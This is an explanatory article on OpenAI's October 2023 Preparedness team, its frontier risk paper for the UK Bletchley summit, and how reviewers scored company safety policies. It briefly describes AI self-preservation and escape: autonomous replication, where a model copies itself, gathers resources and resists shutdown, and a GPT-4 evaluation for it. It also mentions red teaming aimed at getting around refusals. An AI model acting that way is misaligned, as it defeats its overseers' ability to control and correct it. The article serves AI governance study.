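# OpenAI's October 2023 Preparedness team launch and its frontier risk paper for the Bletchley Park summit

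## What did the British government ask AI companies for before the Bletchley summit?

On 26 October 2023, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published two documents about the most severe risks from advanced AI. The launch post, *Frontier risk and preparedness*, announced a research team called Preparedness and a public contest on catastrophic misuse. The frontier risk paper, *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (OpenAI, 2023), responded to a request from the British government, which hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park a week later.

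The frontier risk paper is hard to understand without that request, because its headings largely follow a list of nine areas that the government drew up. Its central promise, a policy that would tie the development of new models to measured risk, falls under the first area.

### Four terms

The summit dealt with frontier AI. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model that can handle a wide variety of tasks and matches or exceeds the most capable existing models. OpenAI's launch post used a slightly narrower definition, covering only models that "will exceed" the best existing ones. GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, meets the British definition but not OpenAI's.

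Model weights are the numbers, usually many billions of them, that a model acquires in training and that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the company's permission, and can often remove its safeguards. That is why theft of the weights comes up so often in these documents, and why it matters whether a company releases them for anyone to download (called open-sourcing at the time). Once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, the company can't withdraw the model as it could if the model ran only on its own servers.

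Red teaming means testing a model by having people try to make it do harm. Testers might ask for help with a poison, or look for wording that gets around a refusal. Companies use it alongside model evaluations, which have fixed questions and reproducible scores.

A responsible scaling policy is a company's advance statement of which model capabilities would require which safeguards, or a pause. The idea was only weeks old. Anthropic (2023), a rival of OpenAI, put the first such policy into effect on 19 September, focusing on disasters that could cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A week later, METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, published a general definition in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR wanted each policy to specify the level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections,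 and the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to keep deploying or scaling up models until those protections improve. METR thought that wide adoption of good policies would significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe. It also expected that voluntary commitments would not be enough to contain the risk, and offered the idea as a first step that worried companies could take on their own.

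### The July 2023 commitments

Britain was building on an American precedent. On 21 July 2023, President Biden brought seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) to the White House to announce voluntary pledges, which the administration summarised in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* gives the full text of the companies' eight pledges. The companies promised to red-team new models, with help from outside experts, and to share information about risks with one another and with governments. They would guard the weights of unreleased models and reward outsiders who report flaws. They would also develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on what their models can and can't do, and prioritize research on harms to society. The last pledge was to build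 AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The pledges about particular models covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, which excluded GPT-4. The companies intended all the pledges to last only until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

The more serious gap was in what happens after a test. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien pointed out that the companies had promised to red-team their models without saying how the results would affect the decision to release one. Under the literal wording of the pledges, a company could find that its new model gave real help to a would-be poisoner, report the finding, and release the model anyway, though perhaps none would have done so.

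### The September request and the nine areas

The British government opened formal talks with other countries and AI companies on 4 September. On 19 September, Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, set out the summit's five objectives in the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023). One was to settle "appropriate measures which individual organisations should take" to make frontier AI safer. That month Donelan also asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies, according to the UK government's press release of 27 October, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*.

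The UK government asked the companies to outline their policies "across nine areas of AI safety", according to the page on their answers in its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). The table describes the nine areas in plain words and matches them with the July pledges.

| Area | What the company would describe | July 2023 counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible capability scaling | How it manages risk as its models grow more capable, including dangers that have not appeared yet | None |
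| Model evaluations and red teaming | How it tests models for dangerous abilities, and whether outsiders may test them | Red teaming |
| Model reporting and information sharing | What it tells governments, other companies, users and the public | Information sharing; public reports |
| Security controls, including securing model weights | How it keeps others from stealing its models | Protection of unreleased weights |
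| Reporting structure for vulnerabilities | How an outsider who finds a flaw can report it | Rewards for outside reports |
| Identifiers of AI-generated material | How people can tell that a machine made something | Marking of sound and images |
| Research on risks posed by AI | What safety research it does and shares | Research on harms to society |
| Preventing and monitoring model misuse | How it watches for harmful use after release and responds | None |
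| Data input controls and audits | How it vets training data and removes material likely to make a model dangerous | None |

The government traced six of the nine areas to commitments companies had made in July. It said it went further because managing the risk would "likely require further measures than those already committed to". Of the three areas it added, data controls apply before training starts, misuse monitoring applies after release, and capability scaling covers everything between the decision to build a model and the decision to release it. The government left out the July pledge to build AI for good causes.

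### The seven practices under capability scaling

The addition of capability scaling fills the gap Ee and O'Brien had found. According to the press release, a company would set out in advance which risks it will monitor, who will be told if they appear, and at what level of danger it would slow down or pause. Donelan called capability scaling "a kind of smoke alarm".

In the Emerging Processes paper the UK government broke the idea into seven practices:

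1. Assess the risks before developing a model and again before deploying it, and keep monitoring afterwards. The assessment should include unlikely but severe harms. It should start before training, because even an unreleased model can do damage if it leaks. A substantial change, such as giving the model access to new tools, could call for a fresh assessment.
2. Fix risk thresholds in advance. These should rest on specific, testable observations, so that different people with the same information would agree on whether a model has crossed the line. Companies can set them deliberately low, to avoid overshooting the level that really worries them.
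3. Commit in advance to particular safeguards at each threshold, and go ahead with certain steps only if those safeguards are in place. Then assess the risk that remains. The company would tell the government when a model reaches a threshold, and again before deployment.
4. Fit the safeguards to the stage of use. Training, internal use, public release, internet access and open-sourcing each carry different dangers. Small or reversible releases should come before large or irreversible ones.
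5. Prepare to pause development or deployment if a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready. That may mean warning customers that they could lose access, and having plans to limit the disruption.
6. Share the details of risk assessments and safeguards with governments and other AI companies.
7. Set up internal accountability and outside verification. The board might approve the policy, named individuals might answer for key decisions, and outsiders should be able to check that the company does what it wrote down.

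Suppose a company worries that a future model could help criminals break into computer networks. It would write down in advance what test result would count as too much help and which protections it would need at that point, such as stronger security around the weights and a filter on users' requests. If a model in training reached that result before the protections existed, the company would stop the training run and inform the government. It is important that the company makes this decision before it has spent a large sum on the model and before a competitor has released something similar.

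The commitment to stop is in the practice on safeguards, where a company agrees to proceed only under certain conditions. The practice on pausing mostly covers logistics, so a company could have a good plan for warning its customers about a pause without ever saying what would trigger one. Whether a company would stop depends mostly on its thresholds, which the government was least sure anyone could set well. It conceded in the same paper that the science of evaluation was too young for any fixed set of tests to catch every risk reliably, and suggested that companies also use expert forecasts and unexpected findings from open-ended testing.

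### How much force the request had

The British government asked for very little. It wrote that it was "not suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies" and described its paper as a "potential menu" for a very small number of companies. It said that the companies were best placed to judge which practices applied to them, and acknowledged that some might turn out to be infeasible or undesirable. A company that skipped an area or covered it only in generalities risked some embarrassment but no penalty.

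Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues treated the government's list as a standard. They counted 42 practices across its nine areas, called them best practices that companies "should be following", and scored six companies against them. That is a reasonable use of the list, and probably the only way to get much accountability out of it, but the government had declined to require the practices.

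The order of events also matters for those grades. OpenAI published its two posts on 26 October. The government released the Emerging Processes paper on 27 October, with links to the companies' policies, and the summit followed on 1 and 2 November. In the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a statement of 9 November, Donelan said the companies had published their policies in response to the government's overview of practices, but OpenAI had published its answer a day before the overview came out. The government had consulted companies while drafting, so OpenAI may well have seen a version, but it replied to nine headings rather than point by point to the 42 practices.

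Official sources also differ on the number of companies. The press release lists six: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The policy page and Donelan's statement list seven because Inflection, a start-up building a personal AI assistant, joined the list late.

In a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October, the day of OpenAI's posts, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that the only people testing frontier models were the people building them, and that "we should not rely on them marking their own homework". *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, recounts that he also said Britain would not "rush to regulate". Instead, the government would test models itself through a new AI Safety Institute. At the summit the companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models, but this agreement was also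 voluntary.

Donelan reported to the House of Commons on 9 November. According to the official record, Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023), Matt Rodda, an MP from the Labour opposition, asked how the government would compel a new company to join a voluntary scheme and what would happen if an existing member stopped cooperating. Donelan did not name a mechanism. She replied that a law would take about a year to pass while the next models were six months away, and that ministers needed to understand the risks before writing permanent rules. She accepted that Britain would "eventually have to legislate".

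The argument about timing had some merit in November 2023 but is weaker now. Labour won the 2024 election on a promise of binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models, but Ritchie and colleagues found in July 2025 that it had not yet introduced them. California acted first. Its Senate Bill 53, excerpted in the December 2025 version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that includes thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

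## What did OpenAI say the Preparedness team would do?

In the launch post, OpenAI raised three questions and left them for the Preparedness team to answer. The first was how dangerous frontier models are when people misuse them, now and in the future. The second was how to build a framework for monitoring, predicting and guarding against dangerous capabilities. The third was what malicious people might do with the weights of an OpenAI frontier model if they stole them.

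The question about theft affects what a company has to measure, because a thief can often remove the safeguards. Testing the finished product with its safeguards on therefore reveals fairly little about what a stolen copy could do.

The Preparedness team would combine capability assessment, evaluations and internal red teaming. Its work would cover models from OpenAI's next ones to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. OpenAI also wanted the team to forecast risks, because safeguards take time to build and test results may come too late to be much use.

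### Madry's account of the job

OpenAI chose Aleksander Madry (spelled Mądry in his academic papers) to lead the team. Madry is a professor of computing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he directed the Center for Deployable Machine Learning. His early papers are mostly about algorithms for networks, but he later became known for work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model fail. That work is decent preparation for a job that consists largely of working out how someone could deliberately make a system fail.

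Madry joined OpenAI in May 2023, according to a TechCrunch report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Forms Team To Study 'Catastrophic' AI Risks, Including Nuclear Threats*. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI moved him from the Preparedness team to work on AI reasoning in 2024.

Aleksander Mądry, the head of Preparedness, explained the team's purpose twice in December 2023. In a statement to the US Senate's AI Insight Forum, *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023), he said he wanted to replace hypothetical scenarios with measurements and "data-driven predictions of catastrophic risk". He also wanted OpenAI to develop safeguards before it needed them, and to weigh AI's benefits along with its dangers.

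Three days later, in his talk *Preparedness @ OpenAI* (2023), Madry was more candid about the difficulties. He said that elaborate scenarios help a team decide what to look for, but eventually someone has to judge whether a risk is real yet. He thought anyone who says "not yet" needs very good grounds, and he admitted that the field had little science to provide them. He also worried that a model could gain an ability nobody notices. More people would then have reason to steal it, while the company's security might still be designed for a weaker model.

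### The four risk categories

OpenAI's launch post listed four categories of catastrophic risk but did not describe the harm OpenAI had in mind for any of them. On 9 December, Madry told an audience that the team covered anything catastrophic, "whatever catastrophic means for you". *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the first version of the policy OpenAI had promised in October, described the harms on 18 December. It also defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or kill or severely harm many people.

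**Individualized persuasion** means using a model to change what a particular person believes or does. Strong persuasion usually takes a lot of human effort, such as a long conversation with a campaigner, and OpenAI worried mostly that a model could supply it to millions of people at almost no cost. The harms OpenAI described range from ordinary scams to swaying elections and extracting secrets. OpenAI shortened the name to "persuasion" in December and had stopped tracking the category by April 2025, according to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

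**Cybersecurity** covers using a model to break into or disrupt computer systems. Few people have the skill to carry out an attack, and they mostly learn it from experience, so a model that could stand in for an experienced attacker would increase the number and quality of attacks. In the worst case OpenAI described, a single person could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems. The category does not cover protecting OpenAI's own weights. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger Zvi wanted OpenAI to emphasize that more.

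**CBRN threats** are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model can recite chemistry without adding to the danger, so OpenAI compared its help with what people can already get from textbooks and search engines. OpenAI's concern grew with the number of people a model would enable, so helping experts work faster was bad, but helping people with only basic training was much worse because there are far more of them. OpenAI was especially worried about biological and chemical weapons because their materials are easier to get.

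**Autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA)** is a model's ability to copy itself, gather resources such as money or computing power, and adjust when people try to shut it down. Criminals could use such a model to run operations that are hard to stop, or the model might escape its developer's control on its own. In December OpenAI renamed the category "model autonomy" and added AI research to it, because a model that can do this research alone might improve itself faster than people could respond.

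OpenAI wrote that the list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". It had looked for the smallest set of warning signs that would cover every catastrophe it could reasonably imagine, and it acknowledged that the categories overlap. For example, a fraudster who talks an employee into revealing a password is using persuasion to get into a computer system.

### How Preparedness differed from the other safety teams

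OpenAI already had two safety teams. Safety Systems worked on making its current models safe to release. Superalignment, under chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, worked on how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. In the frontier risk paper, OpenAI gave Superalignment four years to solve that problem and said it planned to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by June 2023 to the effort. It gave no comparable figure for Preparedness.

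In his talk, Madry placed the teams on a spectrum. Safety Systems dealt with bad people exploiting OpenAI's systems, Superalignment with bad AIs harming people, and Preparedness with "bad people doing bad things with AI". He explained that Preparedness would differ from Safety Systems, despite the similar descriptions, by studying how the abilities of bad actors change over time. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) also distinguished the teams by time, with Safety Systems handling today's tools, Preparedness the most powerful models during development and release, and Superalignment future systems that surpass humans.

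Safety Systems would try to make sure that ChatGPT refuses to help someone make a poison. Preparedness would test whether the model in training could give more dangerous help with poisons than the last one, and estimate when a future model might help a complete beginner. Superalignment would work on how to supervise a model whose answers no human expert can check.

ARA fits this division poorly. A model that copies itself to avoid being shut down sounds more like a bad AI than a bad person, so under Madry's slogan ARA would belong to Superalignment. OpenAI assigned it to Preparedness, perhaps because researchers can test whether a model has the ability before anyone knows how to control a model that does.

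The team was small for such a broad assignment. Axios reported in December that it had four members, including Madry, who expected to expand it to between 15 and 20, about the size of each of the other two teams. Madry was recruiting national security experts from outside the AI world, according to IBJ's *OpenAI lays out plan for dealing with dangers of AI*. OpenAI had also begun talks with organizations including the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees US nuclear weapons technology, about how to study the risks properly. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team, and OpenAI denied it.

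### The promised policy

The team's most important task was to write and maintain a Risk-Informed Development Policy (RDP). OpenAI said the policy would describe how the company would evaluate and monitor frontier models, set out protective actions, and create a governance structure for accountability and oversight during development. The policy would add to OpenAI's existing work on model safety before and after release.

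In the frontier risk paper, OpenAI explained why it did not call its policy a responsible scaling policy. A model can become much more capable without becoming much larger, for example through better algorithms, and OpenAI wanted the policy to apply however a model improved. That is a sensible reason to avoid the word "scaling", although METR's definition of the term had already tied safeguards to a model's capabilities rather than its size.

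The launch post left out the parts of the policy that would constrain OpenAI. It gave no threshold at which a model would be too dangerous to release or develop further, no deadline for setting one, and no person or body with the power to stop a model. "A spectrum of protective actions" could mean a complete halt to training or just a few extra filters. The announcement was a normal way to start a project but not yet much of a safety commitment, because OpenAI had said who would write the policy before settling what it would require.

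When a hiring notice for the team appeared on an online forum, one reader was surprised that such a focused team would write this policy. The reader thought the core of any responsible scaling policy was large commitments about when to scale and deploy, which might require a company to stop scaling for months or years. The concern is fair, because a few researchers can design a test for dangerous capabilities but can't commit the company to giving up a product launch unless its leaders agree.

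By December Madry had given some details of the policy, which OpenAI now called the Preparedness Framework. He told the Senate forum that it would include thresholds that trigger changes to security, development and deployment. In his talk he said it would give guidance on when OpenAI would stop deploying or developing a model, and that the whole company had helped shape the part on enforcement. A new Safety Advisory Group, with members from the research, product and safety teams, would make recommendations. Madry also mentioned safety drills, a fast track for urgent findings, and monthly reports to the advisory group and OpenAI's leadership.

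An audience member objected that a group made up entirely of OpenAI employees has an obvious selection bias. Madry agreed that groupthink was a danger. He said the group could take outside advice and that OpenAI was helping to build a community of independent auditors, but he did not offer outsiders a seat or a vote. In the talk, he described the group's role as making recommendations and did not say who would make the final decision.

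Who could overrule whom was already a contested question at OpenAI. In November its board had fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Madry was among a small group of leaders who quit in response, IBJ reported. He returned when Altman was reinstated five days later. Madry was responsible for drafting OpenAI's rules on oversight, and the firing was the board's most drastic use of its own oversight powers. But it is hard to know how much to infer from his resignation, since people had many reasons to object to the firing.

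### The Preparedness Challenge

OpenAI launched a public contest along with the team, partly to find risks it had missed and partly to find recruits. The entry form asked people to imagine that they were malicious and had unrestricted access to four OpenAI models: Whisper, which transcribes speech; Voice, which turns text into speech; GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that can interpret images; and DALL·E 3, which generates images. They had to describe the most unusual misuse that was still probable and could be catastrophic, and could attach a PDF of up to three pages. The form also served as a job application, asking entrants to imagine that they had joined the Preparedness team.

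Entries closed on 31 December 2023. Up to ten winners would each receive $25,000 in credits for using OpenAI's models through its programming interface, or API, for a maximum total of $250,000.

OpenAI later added the results to the launch post. It had received hundreds of entries in half a dozen languages and graded them on technical rigor, uniqueness, the scale of the possible damage, and clarity. The best entries included proofs of concept and showed what AI would add over doing the same thing without it. OpenAI announced ten winners but named only nine. Their subjects included finance, health care, aviation, blackmail, cyberattacks and the exposure of private information.

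Roughly 70% of entrants emphasized that OpenAI's models could make malicious people more persuasive, for example at radicalizing others online or influencing politics. Judging by their titles, though, none of the nine named winners' entries was mainly about political persuasion. The grading probably explains much of this, since an idea that hundreds of people share will not score well for uniqueness.

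The 70% figure is weak evidence about where the danger lies. The entrants were self-selected, and OpenAI did not report who they were. OpenAI had also steered them towards persuasion, which came first in the launch post's list of categories. The sample answer on the entry form described someone using AI to deceive workers at critical infrastructure sites, and a contest built around voice and image models was likely to attract ideas about impersonation and propaganda. People with specialist knowledge of weapons may also have had good reasons not to submit their best ideas through a web form.

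A contest like this is more useful for finding possible risks than for measuring how common or likely they are. One good entry can reveal a danger the company had overlooked, even if the entrants are not a representative group. OpenAI said the contest had helped it find new types of risk, but it did not say which winning ideas were new to it. The contest also came too late to have much influence on the first version of the policy, which OpenAI published 13 days before entries closed.

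A lack of surprising entries also could not have shown that OpenAI's list was complete. Zvi thought that unknown unknowns would probably be the most important risks, and that no small team could discover everything the public would get out of a model after its release. Madry had a similar view, and saw it as a reason to release models carefully and learn from how people used them. But he warned in the same talk that by the time a company discovers a model doing serious harm, it may be too late to act. A contest held before release can reduce that problem a little by having more people look for risks early. But this contest asked every entrant to play a malicious person, so it was a poor way to find unintended catastrophes.

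## How did OpenAI answer the nine requests, and how was the answer judged?

OpenAI's frontier risk paper has a section for each of the nine areas. The sections on testing and public reporting mostly describe work OpenAI had finished, while the section on capability scaling, which the government put first, mostly describes a policy OpenAI had not written yet.

### Capability scaling and the argument over its name

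On capability scaling, OpenAI repeated the launch post's promises of evaluations, monitoring and a governance structure. It added that understanding of catastrophic risk was "nascent", so it would keep revising its estimate of how dangerous its current models were. Of the government's seven practices, OpenAI promised risk assessment and accountability but offered very little on the others. As in the launch post, it set no thresholds and no conditions for a pause.

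OpenAI defended its decision not to call the policy a responsible scaling policy, arguing that capability can jump without an increase in scale. For example, a company might test for dangerous capabilities only when it trains a model with four times as much computing power as the last one. If its researchers then discovered a better training method, the next model could be far more capable with the same computing power, and no test would be due.

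It's not clear that anyone was proposing such a rule, though. The British heading was "responsible *capability* scaling". Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which answered the same request, defined scaling as "broadly increasing the capabilities and intelligence of AI systems". Anthropic did plan to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", but that measure counts better methods as well as more hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have disagreed more about the word "scaling" than about what a policy should cover.

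Other critics, including Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had a deeper objection to the name. Soares wants an indefinite pause on progress towards AGI. In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, he wrote that there was no responsible scaling of frontier AI at the time, because any technical step towards smarter-than-human AI carried an unacceptable risk. He thought companies were wrong to plan to keep scaling by default until some vague condition was met. He wanted them to stay where they were unless they could show a real need to go further. Changing the name to "Risk-Informed Development Policy" doesn't address that objection, because the default is still to develop.

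### The altered text

OpenAI's frontier risk paper defended the name "Risk-Informed Development Policy", but later copies no longer contain it. The name appears in OpenAI's note as Soares quoted it in 2023, and Microsoft's answer to the British government also referred to OpenAI's "in-progress Risk-Informed Development Policy". A later copy in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, has "Preparedness Framework" throughout, even in the note explaining the choice of name. The database still dates the document to 26 October 2023.

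It is unclear when OpenAI changed the name, and its launch post still had the old one in June 2026. Microsoft's answer also exists in two versions. In a copy that AGORA collected in October 2024, Microsoft (2023) called OpenAI's policy the "Responsible Development Policy", a third name.

The change looks fairly harmless. Apart from the name, the sentences that Soares and his colleague Matthew Gray quoted in 2023 match the later copy word for word, and that copy still describes the policy as under development, so the edit does not suggest that OpenAI had finished it before the summit. There may have been other edits. The section on capability scaling lists "autonomy" among the risks, which is close to the term OpenAI adopted in December, while the section on research uses October's term, "autonomous replication and adaptation". The difference could come from a second revision or from loose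 drafting. Either way, the later copy is not a safe source for OpenAI's exact words in October 2023.

### The Deployment Safety Board

The most concrete item in OpenAI's answer on capability scaling was an existing body, the Deployment Safety Board it shared with Microsoft, its main partner. According to OpenAI, the board approved decisions by either company to deploy models above a certain capability threshold. OpenAI thought it already had some features of a responsible scaling policy because it concentrated on the most capable systems, relied heavily on adversarial testing, and explicitly considered alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

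Microsoft gave more detail. The companies set up the board's processes in 2021, before any outside commitment required them, and jointly defined the capability thresholds that trigger a review. Staff then prepared detailed records of how they had identified, measured and managed the model's risks. After the joint review, Microsoft separately reviewed each product that used the model, because a product can have safeguards that the model alone lacks.

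The two companies described the board's record a little differently. OpenAI called GPT-4 "the first eligible deployment", while Microsoft said the companies had used the process on "several frontier models, including GPT-4". Both statements can be true if the other models came after GPT-4. If OpenAI was right, no earlier release, including the model behind the original ChatGPT in November 2022, had met the threshold.

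Neither company gave the threshold in its section on capability scaling, so an outsider could not tell which models the board should review. OpenAI wrote that the board dealt with deployment and not with earlier steps, such as whether to train a model of a certain scale or capability. A model that was dangerous even before deployment, because someone might steal it, could therefore exist for months before the board reviewed it. The promised policy was supposed to cover that earlier period. OpenAI said it would draw on lessons from the board's review of GPT-4 when writing the policy, but did not say what those lessons were.

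### What OpenAI reported about GPT-4

OpenAI's section on model evaluations and red teaming has the most evidence. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI had outside testers look for four kinds of frontier risk: help with CBRN weapons, help with cyberattacks, dangers from connecting the model to other tools, and self-replication. It reported findings on three of them.

**CBRN.** Testers chose a set of questions and put them to both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without reducing accuracy. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 was not enough on its own for someone to develop or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It saw the main danger in the model's ability to find obscure public information and explain it to non-experts.

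The comparison with search engines was a good choice, but OpenAI did not report the number of questions or testers, or the average time saved, so "several hours" in "some cases" is hard to interpret. Research time is also only one obstacle to making a weapon. OpenAI ran similar tests on its image generator DALL·E 3 and found minimal risk, partly because its diagrams were inaccurate and partly because anyone using them would still need the ingredients.

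**Cyberattacks.** Outside security experts found that GPT-4 could explain some vulnerabilities if the source code was short enough to read at once. It was poor at building exploits, the programs that turn a vulnerability into a working attack. Other testers found that it struggled to list targets for scams or use recent information, but wrote realistic deceptive messages when given background on the victim. In response, OpenAI trained GPT-4 to refuse malicious requests of this kind and expanded its monitoring.

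OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team later became METR, early access to GPT-4 to test whether the model could copy itself and gather resources. In preliminary experiments, the center found early versions ineffective at this and concluded that GPT-4 probably could not replicate on its own. The versions it tested were not the one OpenAI released.

These findings describe a model from early 2023, so they are not evidence that current models, which are far more capable, are safe. They are still useful as a record of what a leading company considered adequate testing at the time. The UK government suggested letting outside evaluators test versions without safety measures and fine-tune them, meaning train them further, because someone who stole the model could do both. It also wanted tests during training and at regular intervals after release, whereas OpenAI's account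 was almost entirely about tests before release. OpenAI also did not say what result would have stopped it from releasing GPT-4. Ee and O'Brien had found the same gap in the July pledges.

### The other seven areas

For the remaining areas, the table separates what OpenAI said it had already done from what it promised or was still working on. The last column gives examples from the government's list that OpenAI did not address under the same heading. OpenAI published its answer a day before the list came out, so these omissions are not refusals.

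| Area | Already done | Promised or in progress | On the government's list but not in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and information sharing | Public "system cards" on the risks of four models or features | Further system cards | Telling governments about a model before and during training |
| Security | Weights kept within OpenAI and Microsoft; outside audits; simulated break-ins | No specific new measure | Supply-chain checks; plans for AI-related incidents |
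| Vulnerability reports | Rewards of $200 to $20,000 for security flaws | A confidential way for AI companies to warn each other of dangerous capabilities | A stated process for reporting jailbreaks, which get around a model's safeguards |
| Identifying AI-generated material | Internal tests of a tool that recognises DALL·E 3 images | Broad use of some method for sound and images | Marking text; databases of a model's output |
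| Safety research | A $1 million cybersecurity grant program | The work of the Superalignment and Preparedness teams | Joint studies of social effects with outside researchers |
| Misuse | Monitoring after release; investigation of reports | Larger operations and faster responses | A plan for withdrawing a model quickly |
| Training data | Filters for some unwanted content; opt-outs for websites and image creators | No specific new measure | Removing material that could make a model dangerous; outside audits |

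OpenAI's answer on training data was the furthest from the request. The government asked companies to look for data that could give a model dangerous abilities, such as information about making weapons. OpenAI described filters for hate speech, adult content, spam and sites that mainly collect personal information, and explained at some length how website owners and artists could keep their work out of its training data. Those measures matter for privacy and copyright but have little to do with catastrophic risk.

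OpenAI mostly described security precautions that an ordinary software company would take. An audit of general security controls is useful, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI could stop a determined foreign government from stealing its model weights. OpenAI had itself raised the question of stolen weights in its launch post.

OpenAI's most novel promise was in its answer on vulnerability reports. It had started a working group in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body it founded with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The group was designing a way for companies to tell each other privately if a model had a dangerous capability, such as deception or serious help with weapons. This could matter a lot, because a capability found in one company's model often appears in its competitors' next models. However, the arrangement would not necessarily include telling governments.

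### The Leverhulme Centre's scores

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and elsewhere, soon graded six of the companies in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*. Fifteen reviewers compared the companies' answers with the government's 42 practices. A company got 2 points for meeting a practice, 1 for possibly meeting it and 0 for failing, for a maximum of 84. At least two people independently assigned and checked each score.

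OpenAI scored 74%, or about 62 points, which was a C on the reviewers' scale and put it in fourth place. Anthropic came first with 82%. Google DeepMind and Microsoft scored 75% each, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues called OpenAI's safety research excellent and its security slightly weaker than other companies'. OpenAI lost most of its points on capability scaling, because it had not published its policy or made clear whether the policy would include risk thresholds, extra safeguards at each threshold, and preparations to pause. The government had listed seven practices in that area, together worth 14 points. Anthropic, the only company with a published policy, finished about seven points ahead of OpenAI overall, so the unpublished policy could account for the whole gap.

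The difference between OpenAI and the two companies just above it means very little. Scores were out of 84 points, so 74% and 75% are probably one point apart, and a reviewer could close the gap by changing a single "fails" to "maybe". Microsoft's score is a bit odd, because it finished slightly ahead of OpenAI even though its answer on capability scaling mostly referred readers to the policy that OpenAI had not finished. Security controls that the reviewers considered excellent helped Microsoft's score.

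The scoring also gives every practice the same weight. Security has eight practices, so it counts for 16 points, more than capability scaling, while safety research counts for 8. This is reasonable for a quick review, but nobody had decided that security matters twice as much as research. The government had said that its list was not in order of importance.

The UK government had also called the list optional and published it on the same day as the companies' policies. A zero could therefore mean that a company rejected a practice, had not thought of it, or followed it without mentioning it. The reviewers scored how clearly each document matched the list, and they presented the result as a rapid review open to criticism. Their findings that apply to all six companies are probably more robust. None met the practices on outside scrutiny of training data or on preparing to withdraw a model in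 a worst case. Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded more broadly, in the University of Cambridge's *The AI Summit was a promising start*, that the world could not rely on voluntary self-regulation.

### Why other reviewers ranked OpenAI higher

Soares and Gray read the same six answers for MIRI and rated OpenAI much higher relative to its competitors. Soares ranked OpenAI a close second to Anthropic. Gray, who had read the answers more carefully, thought the two were about equally good.

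| Company | Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues | Soares | Gray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% (1st) | 1st | Joint 1st |
| Google DeepMind | 75% (joint 2nd) | 3rd | 3rd |
| Microsoft | 75% (joint 2nd) | 4th | 4th |
| OpenAI | 74% (4th) | 2nd | Joint 1st |
| Amazon | 58% (5th) | 5th | 5th |
| Meta | 48% (6th) | 6th | 6th |

The rankings differ mainly on OpenAI. This is partly because, as Gray pointed out, the Leverhulme reviewers assessed whether the answers satisfied the government's requests, not whether the policies were good. He and Soares were looking for signs that a company took the worst outcomes seriously. OpenAI had said that existing methods for controlling AI would fail on systems much smarter than people. Gray considered its four-year plan to find better methods "wildly unrealistic", but he gave OpenAI credit for admitting the problem and making a prediction that could be proved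 wrong. This could earn very little in the Leverhulme scoring, where every company got full marks for conducting safety research, a practice the reviewers themselves suspected was too vague.

Soares and Gray also drew on what they already knew about the companies. Gray thought this was unavoidable, because a company that gives bland answers leaves a reviewer with little to evaluate. He asked whether it really matters that one company offers up to $15,000 for a reported bug and another up to $20,000. The drawback is that such rankings depend heavily on the reviewer's impressions. In an earlier draft, Soares had ranked Microsoft above DeepMind, but Gray talked him out of it.

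Soares thought that none of the policies, even those he ranked highly, was close to adequate. He would have given every company an F, though some "a much higher F grade than others". He wanted independent actuaries to estimate the risk each company imposed on everyone else, so that governments would not have to rely on the companies' own assessments.

One blogger who reviewed the answers after the summit came to a similar view, placing OpenAI clearly second, partly because it put catastrophic risk at the centre of its answer and had spent more than six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it. But he complained that the policy did not commit OpenAI to anything, since it had no numbers and did not specify which findings would lead to which actions.

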